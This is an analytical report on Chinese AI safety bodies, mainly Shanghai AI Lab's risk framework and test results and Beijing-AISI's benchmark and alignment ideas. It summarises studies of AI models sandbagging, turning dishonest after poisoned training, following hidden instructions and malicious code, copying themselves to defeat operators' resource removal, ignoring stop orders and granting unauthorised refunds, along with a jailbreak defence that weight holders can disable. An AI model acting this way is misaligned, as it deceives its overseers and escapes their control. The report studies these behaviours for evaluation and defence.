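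It helps to build and test models in the same place because some of the laboratory's tests involve retraining a model to see whether its behaviour gets worse or whether a remedy works. Retraining takes engineers who train models for a living and a lot of computing power.

### The AI-45° law

Zhou also has a reason of principle, which is that safety should rise in step with capability. He presented this at the 2024 conference as the "AI-45° law". The name comes from a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A developer who improves both equally moves along a 45-degree line, and a developer below the line has let safety fall behind.

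The law describes how AI should develop but doesn't guarantee that it will develop that way. In the laboratory's own tests in 2025, newer models tended to score worse on safety in hacking, persuasion and collusion, so the industry was moving away from the line in at least those areas.

The law is weak as a measure because capability and safety have no common unit, so anyone who draws the graph can change the angle by stretching an axis. A developer therefore can't use the law to work out how much safety work a given improvement in coding skill requires. It has been more successful as a slogan, and Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the state planning agency, praised it at the 2025 conference as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

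Zhou has since proposed five levels of general AI, with safety standards for each. A system at the fourth level, "Architect", would outperform 99 percent of human experts in many fields. Zhou wants such a system to be able to reflect on itself as it evolves, but that ability would be hard to test.

The laboratory groups its practical work under the name SafeWork. SafeWork-F1 is the risk framework. SafeWork-V1 is research into ways to prove mathematically that code written by AI agents does what it should, and SafeWork-T1 is a platform for training safe reasoning models faster.

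SafeWork-R1 is a model that handles text and images and reasons before it answers. The laboratory built it by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B with rewards for safe behaviour. In a July 2025 paper, the laboratory reports that SafeWork-R1 improved on the Alibaba model by an average of 46.54 percent on safety benchmarks, with no loss of general ability.

This result is useful because developers often worry that safety training will make a model less helpful. But it shows only half of what the law calls for, because safety rose while general ability stayed about the same, a vertical move on Zhou's graph. The laboratory that trained the model also measured the improvement, and good benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model will resist a determined attacker.

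### Six stages from a list of dangers to a decision

The laboratory released version 1.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, co-written with Concordia AI, in July 2025. The framework guides developers of general-purpose models through six stages. Its approach comes from ordinary risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a useful way to identify, analyse and reduce AI risks.

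In the first stage, the developer identifies what could go seriously wrong. AI45Lab's project website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts these risks into four groups by source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders. Loss of control comes from a model's own tendency to undermine control, but it also includes cases where people gradually stop supervising a system. Accidents come from human mistakes or a model's misjudgement, especially in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when the technology doesn't fit the institutions around it.

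In the second stage, the developer sets thresholds. A red line marks an intolerable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, usually a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome.

The third stage is analysis, in which the developer works out how a threat could turn into harm and tests the model. The framework calls its method E-T-C, after three things to examine:

- The deployment environment (E) is where the model runs and what it can reach.
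- The threat source (T) is the person, or the tendency in the model, that would cause the harm.
- The enabling capability (C) is what the model must be able to do.

Harm requires a combination of capability, environment and a threat source. A model that is good at hacking has the capability, but it lacks the environment if it runs on an isolated computer. The risk is much higher if the developer gives the same model internet access and a criminal can use it.

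In the fourth stage, evaluation, the developer judges the test results against the two lines and places the model in one of three zones for each danger. In the green zone, the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it should strengthen the safeguards and control the release. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

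The zone therefore largely determines the fifth stage, mitigation. The sixth stage, governance, continues the process after release, because a model judged safe may later gain new tools. The project's website recommends regular retesting, with dated versions of each assessment.

### Seven areas, July 2025

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the laboratory's new framework straight away to 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and ten from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The laboratory measured general skill at agent tasks with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

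| Area | What the tests measured | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking exercises and attacking without human help | All models green |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, and finding errors in laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and other models | Most models yellow |
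| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Behaving differently when unmonitored during AI development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Setting up working copies without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

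No model crossed a red line. The seven areas cover misuse, loss of control and systemic risk but not accidents, so a green result doesn't mean a hospital or a power company can safely rely on the model.

The results for biology and chemistry were the least conclusive. A model that can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure could help a student or a terrorist, and the test score alone doesn't show how much it would help either. The laboratory acknowledged that it needed to study the threat in more detail before it could say more. Its 2026 update did not return to the subject, although a wrong assessment of this risk could kill more people than a wrong assessment of any other.

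### One model, step by step

Seven months later, the laboratory published version 1.5 of the test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It updates five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and the combined area of biology and chemistry. It lists 13 new models, eight Chinese and five American, though no single test used all 13. The researchers also tested several remedies. Unlike the 2025 report, this version gives scores without assigning zones.

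Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score for cyber offence. In that test, the environment was 32 simulated targets, the threat source was a person who directs an agent to break in, and the capability was everything the agent must do from finding a weakness to exploiting it. The agent had up to five attempts at each target.

| Target | Number | Claude's score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
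| One vulnerable server | 17 | 0.590 | 0.2 | 0.118 |
| Several servers, usually with some secure ones | 7 | 0.370 | 0.3 | 0.111 |
| Servers that the agent must enter one through another | 5 | 0.133 | 0.3 | 0.040 |
| A server behind an up-to-date firewall | 3 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 |

The contributions add up to about 0.335 out of a possible 1. GPT-5.2 came second with 0.280, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the highest-scoring Chinese model with 0.190.

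Liu and colleagues give no cut-off for the total score, so comparing the result with the yellow line depends on what the model could do. Claude broke into 10 of the 17 single servers. In the longest chain, it reached the first machine, but no model reached the last. The laboratory concluded that the threat of advanced attacks by AI alone was still low. This fits the green zone, where it had placed every model for cyber offence in 2025.

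Liu and colleagues write that no model got past the firewalls, but their table of scores shows one success in three for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. If the table is right, Claude got past the kind of defence that real websites use, which strengthens the case for yellow.

The text also wrongly names ByteDance's Seed-OSS as the weakest model, with 0.075, when xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.012. Under the stated rule, each target counts as a pass or a fail, so a score for five chained targets should be a multiple of 0.2. Claude's 0.133 must therefore include partial credit that the rule doesn't mention. These errors don't change which model came first, but the laboratory needs scores that outsiders can reconstruct if it wants its lines to guide release decisions.

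The test is well designed. Ordinary hacking exercises give the model a target that is known to have a flaw. In this test, many agents did worse when secure servers surrounded the vulnerable ones, because they got stuck investigating the secure ones. Older exercises may therefore have overstated how dangerous these models were in practice.

The green result from January 2026 is poor evidence about the models on sale in December. Zhipu's GLM-4.7 scored only 0.166, but in August the company withheld the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, because it was so good at hacking.

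The laboratory also tested a defence in which two agents compete. A red agent attacks a web application and describes how it got in. A blue agent uses that description to repair the code, and then the red agent tries again. After five rounds, the blue agent had repaired the code in 90 percent of cases, and none of its repairs broke the service. When the agents cooperated instead, up to 60 percent of cases ended with the attack blocked only because the service had stopped working. The competing agents also processed over 18 percent less text, which was the measure of computing use.

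### Models that persuade other models

Version 1.5 adds experiments in which models try to persuade other models. In one, a model tried to reverse another's attitude on a topic. Success rates for the ten models tested ranged from 82.2 percent for ByteDance's Doubao to 98.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In another, a model tried to change how the other would vote, and success rates ranged from 65.3 percent for GPT-5.2 to 94.4 percent for Doubao.

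Doubao came last in one experiment and first in the other, so persuasiveness apparently involves more than one skill. The rates also don't show what share of people would change their minds, because developers train models to be agreeable. The laboratory's 2025 report did include conversations with people on nine controversial topics, and more capable models were generally better at changing people's opinions.

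The proposed remedy trains a model to hold its position. The laboratory started from 9,566 records of human behaviour, had GPT-4o add the reasoning people use to resist persuasion, and rewarded two older Qwen models for keeping to their views. Liu and colleagues report that the average change of opinion fell by 62.36 percent in the smaller model and 48.94 percent in the larger one. The 62.36 percent figure relies on an average that doesn't match the individual results, which give a reduction of about 60 percent.

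That is still a large effect. The training could help a company's purchasing agent resist a pushy sales agent, but it does not protect people from manipulation by models, which is the danger that put most models in the yellow zone in 2025.

### One wrong answer in a hundred

The 2025 tests of deception covered "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The laboratory told models what score to aim for and found that those better at following instructions were also better at missing questions on purpose. This shows that a model can hide its ability when asked, but not that any model would do so unprompted.

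In 2026 the laboratory studied how models become dishonest by training four open-weight models on ordinary instructions mixed with different amounts of wrong medical advice. It then pressed them to contradict their stated beliefs on questions unrelated to medicine. Even when wrong advice made up only 1 percent of the mixture, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in a large Qwen3 model and about 24 points in Seed-OSS.

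Subtle errors often did as much harm as blatant ones, and cleaner data helped only somewhat. In a separate experiment, models also became more dishonest when they learned from conversations that simulated biased users had liked. Feedback from real users might have a weaker or stronger effect.

Liu and colleagues measured the increase from the original model, so the retraining itself may account for part of it. A better measure would be the difference between the 1 percent version and their control, which was trained only on clean data. If most of the effect is real, it matters a great deal for open-weight models, because a company that trains a downloaded model on its own records will find it hard to keep errors below 1 percent and may not think to test the retrained model for honesty.

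### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

Most of the 2026 tests under the heading "uncontrolled AI research" examine whether an agent that learns from experience drifts away from safe behaviour, rather than whether AI systems can build better AI systems on their own, as the heading suggests.

In one set of tests, researchers gave 11 models memories of earlier work that had earned high ratings, followed by a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In customer service, GPT-5.2 did nothing unsafe without the memories but acted unsafely in every case with them. A typical fault was offering an unauthorised refund because refunds had pleased customers before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that took no unsafe actions in any of the four fields.

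Each field has about ten cases, so a single case changes a score by about ten percentage points. A jump from zero to 100 percent is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences between models may well be.

In another test, which had 371 cases, an agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found code with a malicious part hidden in it. Depending on the model, agents used the code in 82 to 95 percent of cases. The laboratory then added a reminder that outside code might be unsafe.

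| Model | Unsafe before the reminder | Unsafe after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 93.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 94.1% | 64.5% |
| Grok-4 | 94.4% | 70.0% |
| Doubao | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 88.2% | 86.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that such reminders give "only superficial protection". This is right for most of the models but hard to reconcile with the results for Gemini and Claude, which could apparently recognise the danger but didn't check for it until reminded. Kimi's developer would have to find another solution, such as running outside code where it can't do any damage. An older Gemini model judged which outcomes were unsafe, so it would be worth repeating the test with a different judge.

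The last of these tests took place on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Over 48 hours, agents built with OpenClaw read and wrote posts and could rewrite the file that sets out their character and rules. The laboratory then ran 30 attacks that used hidden instructions. Agents using one such rewritten file resisted these slightly better than before. For example, 10 attacks succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, down from 16.

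This result is less reassuring than it sounds because all four models in the comparison used a file written by a single MiniMax agent. The network was also full of security advice, the subject of 34 of its 100 most popular posts. An agent that spent two days among fraudsters instead might learn something quite different.

### Copying under threat of shutdown

The new replication test used models from the 2025 report, so it doesn't cover GPT-5.2 or the other newer systems. An agent ran a service on a group of computers, with instructions to keep it available, while an automatic process kept removing copies of it to save resources. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate copy that the process wouldn't remove.

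Of 21 versions of the models, 14 never managed this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded most often, 70 percent of the time, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50 percent. Many models kept adding copies where the process was removing them. Gemini 2.5 Flash created the most surplus copies, 90 by the laboratory's count, but succeeded only 20 percent of the time, so a model that is bad at escaping can still waste a lot of computing power.

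The objection to Fudan's early experiments also applies here, because the agents already had the access they needed to make copies. They had also been told to keep the service running, so a successful copy shows obedience at least as much as self-preservation. However, the successful agents completed their task by getting around the operators' decision to free up resources, so an agent can become hard to switch off even without a wish to survive.

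Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory may not have pushed the models as hard as a skilled attacker would. They also acknowledge that, in some areas, it lacked studies of how much AI helps people carry out real attacks and used benchmark scores instead.

Version 1.5 appears to be the latest. The project's website still listed it as current in April 2026, and no headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* up to the end of October announces a successor. The laboratory has also released DeepSight, which combines a testing toolkit with more than 25 datasets and a tool for diagnosing why a model fails. DeepSight helps other groups run similar tests on newer models.

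### Compared with Western frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. None of them is Chinese. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, dates the first policies to late 2023 in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

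Western thresholds usually depend on capability alone, while the Shanghai framework also considers where a model runs and who might misuse it. The difference is smaller in practice because the laboratory's tests also mostly measure capability. The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because it could not assess that risk from a model's capability alone.

Neither side has settled where to set risk thresholds. METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, found that company frameworks are often less rigorous than those in other high-risk industries, and proposed a fuller process that includes risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, also compared company practice with established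 standards. The Shanghai framework's six stages, at least as written, are close to the process Campos and colleagues proposed.

The Shanghai framework differs most from Western ones in what it commits anyone to do. A Western framework is a company's public statement about its own models. METR found that such frameworks commonly include conditions for halting deployment and measures to protect model weights from theft. The Shanghai framework advises developers in general to stop in the red zone, but its publication doesn't commit any company to doing so. Theft is also a minor concern for developers who publish their weights, so they need other safeguards before release.

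Enforcement is weak in both cases. Western companies mostly enforce their own policies and can rewrite them, and several of the documents on METR's list were already in their second or third version. Still, a journalist or an employee can compare what a company did with what it said it would do. They can't hold Alibaba to the Shanghai framework in the same way, because it isn't Alibaba's own policy.

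### Who draws the lines, and who has to obey them

Critics can object that the laboratory both sets the thresholds and tests models against them, so it can choose thresholds that produce acceptable results. Its 2025 test of honesty under pressure gives this objection some force. About 83 percent of models gave in, according to the summary by Liu and colleagues, yet the laboratory put most models in the green zone for deception and scheming. That rating may be justified, because a chatbot that lies under pressure is not necessarily scheming, but a stricter tester could have rated the same results yellow.

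The laboratory can reply that Western companies do the same and also grade their own models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which introduces Concordia AI's monitoring platform, criticises developers' self-assessments for lacking standardisation and independent verification. The Shanghai laboratory does better in one respect, because it tests other developers' models. Its results also don't make Chinese companies look good, as the test with malicious code shows.

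The reply would be stronger if the laboratory also tested its own models. Neither of its two reports includes one, not even SafeWork-R1. It would also help if a second laboratory repeated the tests and set its own risk thresholds. That would be more useful here than adoption by other institutions. According to Zhou's Tsinghua web page, which credits the 2025 report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), international AI safety institutions have adopted the report, but the page names none.

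The other objection, that the framework binds no company, is harder to answer. The laboratory tested models that were already available. If it had found an open-weight model in the red zone, it could have recommended that the developer suspend deployment, but thousands of people might already have had copies.

The framework has no legal force, but it could still influence binding rules. Zhou's working group on national standards could turn a yellow line into a test that developers must run before they publish a model's weights. Its members would first have to agree on numerical cut-offs, which version 1.5 doesn't include for any of its five areas.

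## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing's safety and ethics institutes

Beijing has no single counterpart to the Shanghai laboratory. BAAI, founded two years earlier, builds models and brings scientists together, while much of the city's specialised work on AI safety and ethics takes place in a cluster of institutes around one researcher, Zeng Yi.

### How BAAI came about

The city's science commission and the government of Haidian, the district that contains Peking and Tsinghua universities, set up BAAI in November 2018. The science minister and the mayor attended the unveiling, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) lists the other backers, including both universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi.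 BAAI was the city's way of carrying out the national AI plan of 2017, which set broad goals but left the details to local governments.

BAAI began by funding scientists who mostly worked elsewhere. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) reported that it planned to support 100 scientists a year until 2021, each with more than 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) a year. Of the first 65, only four worked in the private sector. The scientists could study anything except the subjects on a list that BAAI did not publish.

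Huang described BAAI's task as "doing what universities can’t do and what enterprises are reluctant to do" in an interview on Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025) page. In practice, this has mainly meant large models. Under its current head, Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI has claimed more than 47 million downloads of its open-source language models, the South China Morning Post reports. The United States put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, according to LabIndex, a directory of AI laboratories. American companies need a licence to export controlled technology to listed organisations, so BAAI will find it harder to buy advanced chips. American researchers may also be warier of working with it.

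### What BAAI does for safety

In its first months BAAI opened a research centre for AI ethics and safety under Zeng. In May 2019 the centre released the Beijing AI Principles, 15 short principles on how people should develop, use and govern AI. Under them, developers should control risks and respect privacy, and governments should plan for the long term, including for superintelligence. DigiChina thought they might guide future regulation. A month later a national expert committee on which Zeng serves published eight principles in similar language. But the CAC issued the binding rules of 2023, and it drew much more on its experience with online content than on either set of principles.

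BAAI also runs FlagEval, a platform for comparing models, mainly on general abilities such as language and reasoning. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names BAAI among the Chinese bodies that have done substantial work on safety evaluations, but adds that the quality and nature of these evaluations are sometimes unclear.

BAAI's annual conference has probably done more for the field. The first, in 2019, drew 1,500 people, including more than 100 leading experts from China and abroad, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). The 2023 conference included a forum on safety and alignment, where OpenAI's Sam Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke by video. This was a strong hint to Chinese students that alignment was a respectable subject. In March 2024, BAAI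 hosted a dialogue on AI's extreme risks between Chinese and Western scientists.

BAAI's technical safety work in 2025 and 2026 is much less visible than the Shanghai laboratory's. This may be partly because researchers with ties to BAAI usually have university posts and publish under their universities' names. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a guide to the Chinese bodies that foreign AI safety institutes might work with, finds that BAAI does research, standards work and international cooperation. It recommends BAAI as a partner only for international cooperation, but recommends the Shanghai laboratory for technical research and evaluations as well.

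BAAI's leaders also sit on official bodies. In October 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry association that the CAC supervises, set up a committee on AI security with 58 member organisations. A deputy head of the national cyber emergency team became chair, and Huang, as president of BAAI, became a vice-chair alongside Qiao Yu of the Shanghai laboratory. Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* lists the committee's subjects as the security of language models, content security, data, privacy and intellectual property. The post gives Huang, a scientist, regular contact with regulators, but the committee's agenda starts from the regulators' idea of anquan.

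### Three institutes, largely one team

Zeng was a professor for many years at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where his group, the BrainCog Lab, builds AI modelled on the brain. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, lists him under Renmin University instead, so he may have changed employers this year. He also founded the Center for Long-term AI and, in September 2024, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI.

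Beijing-AISI is a city body, unlike Britain's similarly named institute. Liu Chao Lab, a partner group at Beijing Normal University, identifies the municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology as the institute's supervisor. Beijing-AISI works with teams from several universities and CAICT, and with companies such as RealAI. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted that Beijing-AISI was not among the member institutions when the national network CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, though BAAI and the Institute of Automation were.

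The author list of Beijing-AISI's main technical paper gives some idea of its staff. Of the 21 authors, 20 belong to Beijing-AISI, and 17 of those also belong to the BrainCog Lab. Seven list Long-term AI, always alongside another of Zeng's institutes. Adding up the staff of each organisation would therefore count many of these people two or three times.

The Center for Long-term AI is best known for a public opinion survey. TIME (2023) reports that 91 percent of Chinese respondents supported mandatory safety and ethics frameworks for AI models. This is weak evidence of how strongly people feel, because few people anywhere would oppose safety rules described in general terms. The answers might differ if the question mentioned slower or more expensive services.

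The BrainCog Lab does more conventional engineering as well as brain models. Zeng and colleagues developed Jailbreak Antidote, which Beijing-AISI presents among its work, to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The method finds the direction in a model's internal activity that separates refusing from complying, then shifts the activity toward refusal while the model is running. In tests on nine models against ten kinds of attack, adjusting about 5 percent of the internal state worked as well as adjusting all of it. An operator can strengthen or weaken the defence without retraining the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can turn it off.

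### Ninety-four kinds of risk

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Beijing-AISI's largest test so far, which covers 94 kinds of risk, from hate speech to self-replication, in 22 Chinese and American models. For most risks, the researchers gave a model a request or a scenario and had another model judge whether the answer was unsafe. In some tests they added five kinds of jailbreak.

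The table gives the percentage of unsafe results for some of the models, so lower is better.

| Model | Ordinary harmful requests, with jailbreaks | Ignoring an order to stop | Unsafe robot instructions | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 5 | 69.41 | 11.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | Not reported | 100 | 9.02 | 15.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.07 | 82 | 12.72 | 63.21 |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.40 | 5 | 37.26 | 50.11 |
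| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.60 | 33 | 58.68 | 56.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 45.33 | 100 | 65.50 | 36.71 |

None of the 22 models was safe in every area. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the safest on catastrophic risks but the worst with robots. GPT-5.2 was the best with robots but never stopped when ordered to. A buyer who looked only at overall rank would miss these differences.

Jailbreaks succeeded almost five times as often against Speciale, a version of DeepSeek's V3.2 tuned for long reasoning, as against the ordinary version. Tong and colleagues see this as a sign that pushing one ability to the extreme can weaken safety. One pair of models can't establish that, and Speciale did better than the ordinary version on catastrophic risks.

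Some of the other results are doubtful. In the science tests, all 13 models gave unsafe answers to 23–30 percent of plain questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from about 25 percent to under 2 percent when the researchers added jailbreaks, which are supposed to make a model less safe. The paper suggests that ordinary scientific questions can work as accidental jailbreaks. I think it's more likely that many of the plain questions were ones a pharmacist or student might reasonably ask, and that the model refused once the wording became suspicious.

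The test for "scalable oversight", meaning human supervision of work too hard for people to check easily, uses very difficult science questions, so a bad score may show only that the model didn't know the answer. Two models' scores for ignoring an order to stop, listed as 0.11 and 0.09 percent, are almost certainly fractions mislabeled as percentages, which would make the correct figures 11 and 9 percent.

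The catastrophic-risk results come from models' written answers to scenarios, judged by GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested. A model could describe how it would copy itself without doing so, whereas the agents tested at Fudan and in Shanghai had to produce a working copy. Tong and colleagues write that risks such as power-seeking grow disproportionately as autonomy increases, but newer models often scored as less risky on the power-seeking questions. Gemini's Flash model fell from 96.67 percent to 10 percent in one generation, and Kimi from 33.33 percent to zero. Developers may have made their models safer, or the models may have learned to give safe-sounding answers.

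### A machine with a self

Zeng thinks the usual approach to alignment can't work for a system much cleverer than its supervisors, because they can't judge its answers. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues also reject the popular proposal to have weaker models supervise stronger ones, because the stronger model could learn to deceive the weaker ones.

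The philosophical argument draws on Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Confucian thinker. In Zeng's view, an AI contains neither good nor evil before training, and training on human data puts both into it. Feedback from human raters, the usual method, is then supposed to teach it to know good from evil. But Zeng argues that knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self. He concludes that the method is "very misleading" and can't produce a moral machine. One of his co-authors, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, is best known for work improving that method.

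The outer half of the alternative is supervision, in which automated tools look for places where the AI's values differ from people's, and humans keep the final decision. The inner half would give the AI a sense of self, then the ability to work out what others think, and then empathy. This is modeled on mammals, which first cared for their offspring and gradually evolved to care for mates, kin and the group. Zeng hopes that an AI that developed in a similar way would avoid harm because it cared about others, not because a rule forbade it.

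His group has tried a small version of this using the famous Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In a simple virtual world, an agent has its own goal, and breaking things counts as damage. The researchers let the agent simulate the consequences of its actions from the other character's position, and it learned to break the vat to rescue that character. But the designers built concern for the other character into the agent's motivation, so the result doesn't show that a large language model would develop such concern or keep it under pressure.

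The paper concedes that an AI good at reading minds would also be good at manipulating people. This is a serious problem, so Zeng keeps external supervision as well. But if supervision fails against a superintelligence, as he argues, it can hardly be the safeguard when empathy fails.

A sense of self could also give a machine a reason to resist being switched off. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, has argued for nearly the opposite design, an AI that explains the world but has no persistent goals of its own. I think Bengio's design is better, at least until somebody can test whether a machine's empathy is real. Beijing-AISI's benchmark includes a test for models that only pretend to share human values.

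The most contentious part of the proposal is that human values should also change, with people and AI shaping them together. Values do change, and few people would want to keep those of 2026 forever. But a persuasive AI could then convince people to adopt its own values, and the result could count as alignment. The benchmark treats manipulation and the loss of human agency as dangers, so the proposal would need a way to distinguish them from legitimate change.

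Zeng's Western supporters tend to praise his warnings more than his remedy. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, cites his concern about AI's deadly potential. In April 2026 he spoke on existential risk at a meeting in Washington chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to the Institute for AI International Governance (2026) at Tsinghua. In China his interest in moral philosophy sets him apart from the engineers Labenz met.

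### Beijing and Shanghai

Beijing-AISI's benchmark is designed to find as many kinds of risk as possible, including environmental damage and rudeness by robots. It has no equivalent of Shanghai's red and yellow lines, which are meant to guide release decisions. Tong and colleagues call the Shanghai tests valuable but criticize existing benchmarks for concentrating on known hazards and reusing old data. Their own benchmark is broader, but four of its five agent tests come from other researchers.

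The two also seem to have different resources. Shanghai's researchers retrain large models for their tests, while most of Beijing-AISI's tests need only a list of questions and access to the models. BAAI has the engineers and computing experience to do more, but it has used them mainly to build models and software.

Researchers in Beijing have plenty of contact with government. The mayor opened BAAI's 2025 conference, and Zeng has served on a United Nations advisory body as well as the national expert committee. His 2024 essay for Beijing-AISI, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, treats the UN as the main channel for governing AI, which is also the Chinese government's position.

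He also leads the World Internet Conference's programme on AI safety with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. For its 2026 report, Zeng's team used public information to assess 24 countries' readiness for frontier risks on 22 indicators. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Public documents can show that a reporting system exists but not whether anybody uses it.

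The report is milder than Zeng's own statements. It ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks, and says that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. Its many contributors include Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and CAICT, and joint reports rarely go further than their most cautious contributors would like.

None of these positions gives Zeng the direct role in national standards that Zhou Bowen has. Beijing-AISI reports to a city bureau that is mainly responsible for industry.

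## Governance institutes and the national association they formed

Zeng is one of several Chinese experts who hold an academic post, advise the government and speak at international meetings. Many of the others study law, public policy or diplomacy, and some of the best-connected ones work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. During 2024, a few of them pressed for a national body that could engage with Britain's AI safety institute and its counterparts. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which first appeared in February 2025.

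### What the institutes supply

Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance mainly advises on policy. Its dean, Xue Lan, also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. According to Singer and colleagues, the institute recommends how to govern AI in China, studies what other governments do, and organises international conferences that cover frontier risks. Xue led the drafting of a 2024 paper from several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it whoever pays. He also heads Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme that draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China.

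The university's Center for International Security and Strategy, headed by former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, supplies diplomatic experience. It has long held talks on AI and security with American think tanks. Fu's deputy, Xiao Qian, writes for foreign readers about how Beijing and Washington could cooperate. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposed that both governments name emergency contacts for serious AI incidents. She also politely criticized her own government, writing that it had not publicly set out an agenda for the official AI dialogue agreed in May 2026, which left the Americans to shape much of it.

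Some of the center's work is less independent. Its July podcast, *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), described China's new World AI Cooperation Organization as a stronger voice for developing countries, which matches the official description.

Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, in Shanghai, interprets American policy. Ten days after President Trump left Beijing in May 2026, it published *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a long analysis of American officials' statements about AI and chips. Its researchers concluded that Washington was moving from blanket restrictions on chip sales to approving selected sales with conditions. They called chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. They also noted that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to focus on keeping powerful models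 away from criminals and terrorists, which avoids the harder subject of what the two states do themselves.

Nicholas Dirks, who runs the New York Academy of Sciences, co-chairs the Fudan center's international advisory board, according to CCTV Finance's *“China’s Proposal” Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026). Fudan held one of the governance forums at the 2026 Shanghai conference, as Wu (2026) reported in *World AI Conference*.

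Legal scholars have drafted text that lawmakers could adopt. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led a team that published a Model AI Law in August 2023. It would have created a national AI office and a "negative list" of AI products that companies could develop or offer only with a permit. In March 2024, a group around Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published a separate scholars' draft.

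At CnAISDA's launch, Shen Weixing, who directs Tsinghua's Institute of AI and Law, said that an AI law should define AI, set out basic principles, and provide for self-regulation, risk management, transparency and compensation for harm, with duties that match the level of risk. Asked about the balance between safety and growth, he said that the point of safety was to create good conditions for innovation. Developers would have little to fear from this view, which may be why scholars can express it so freely.

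### How advice reaches officials

Chinese academics often reach officials through expert committees attached to ministries, and their ideas can reach the country's top leaders this way. Xue chaired the committee that advised the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI governance. The committee published eight AI principles in 2019 and, in 2021, a set of ethical norms that called on people to "ensure that AI is always under human control". China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 used almost the same words, as did Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, in the English version that Xiao quotes.

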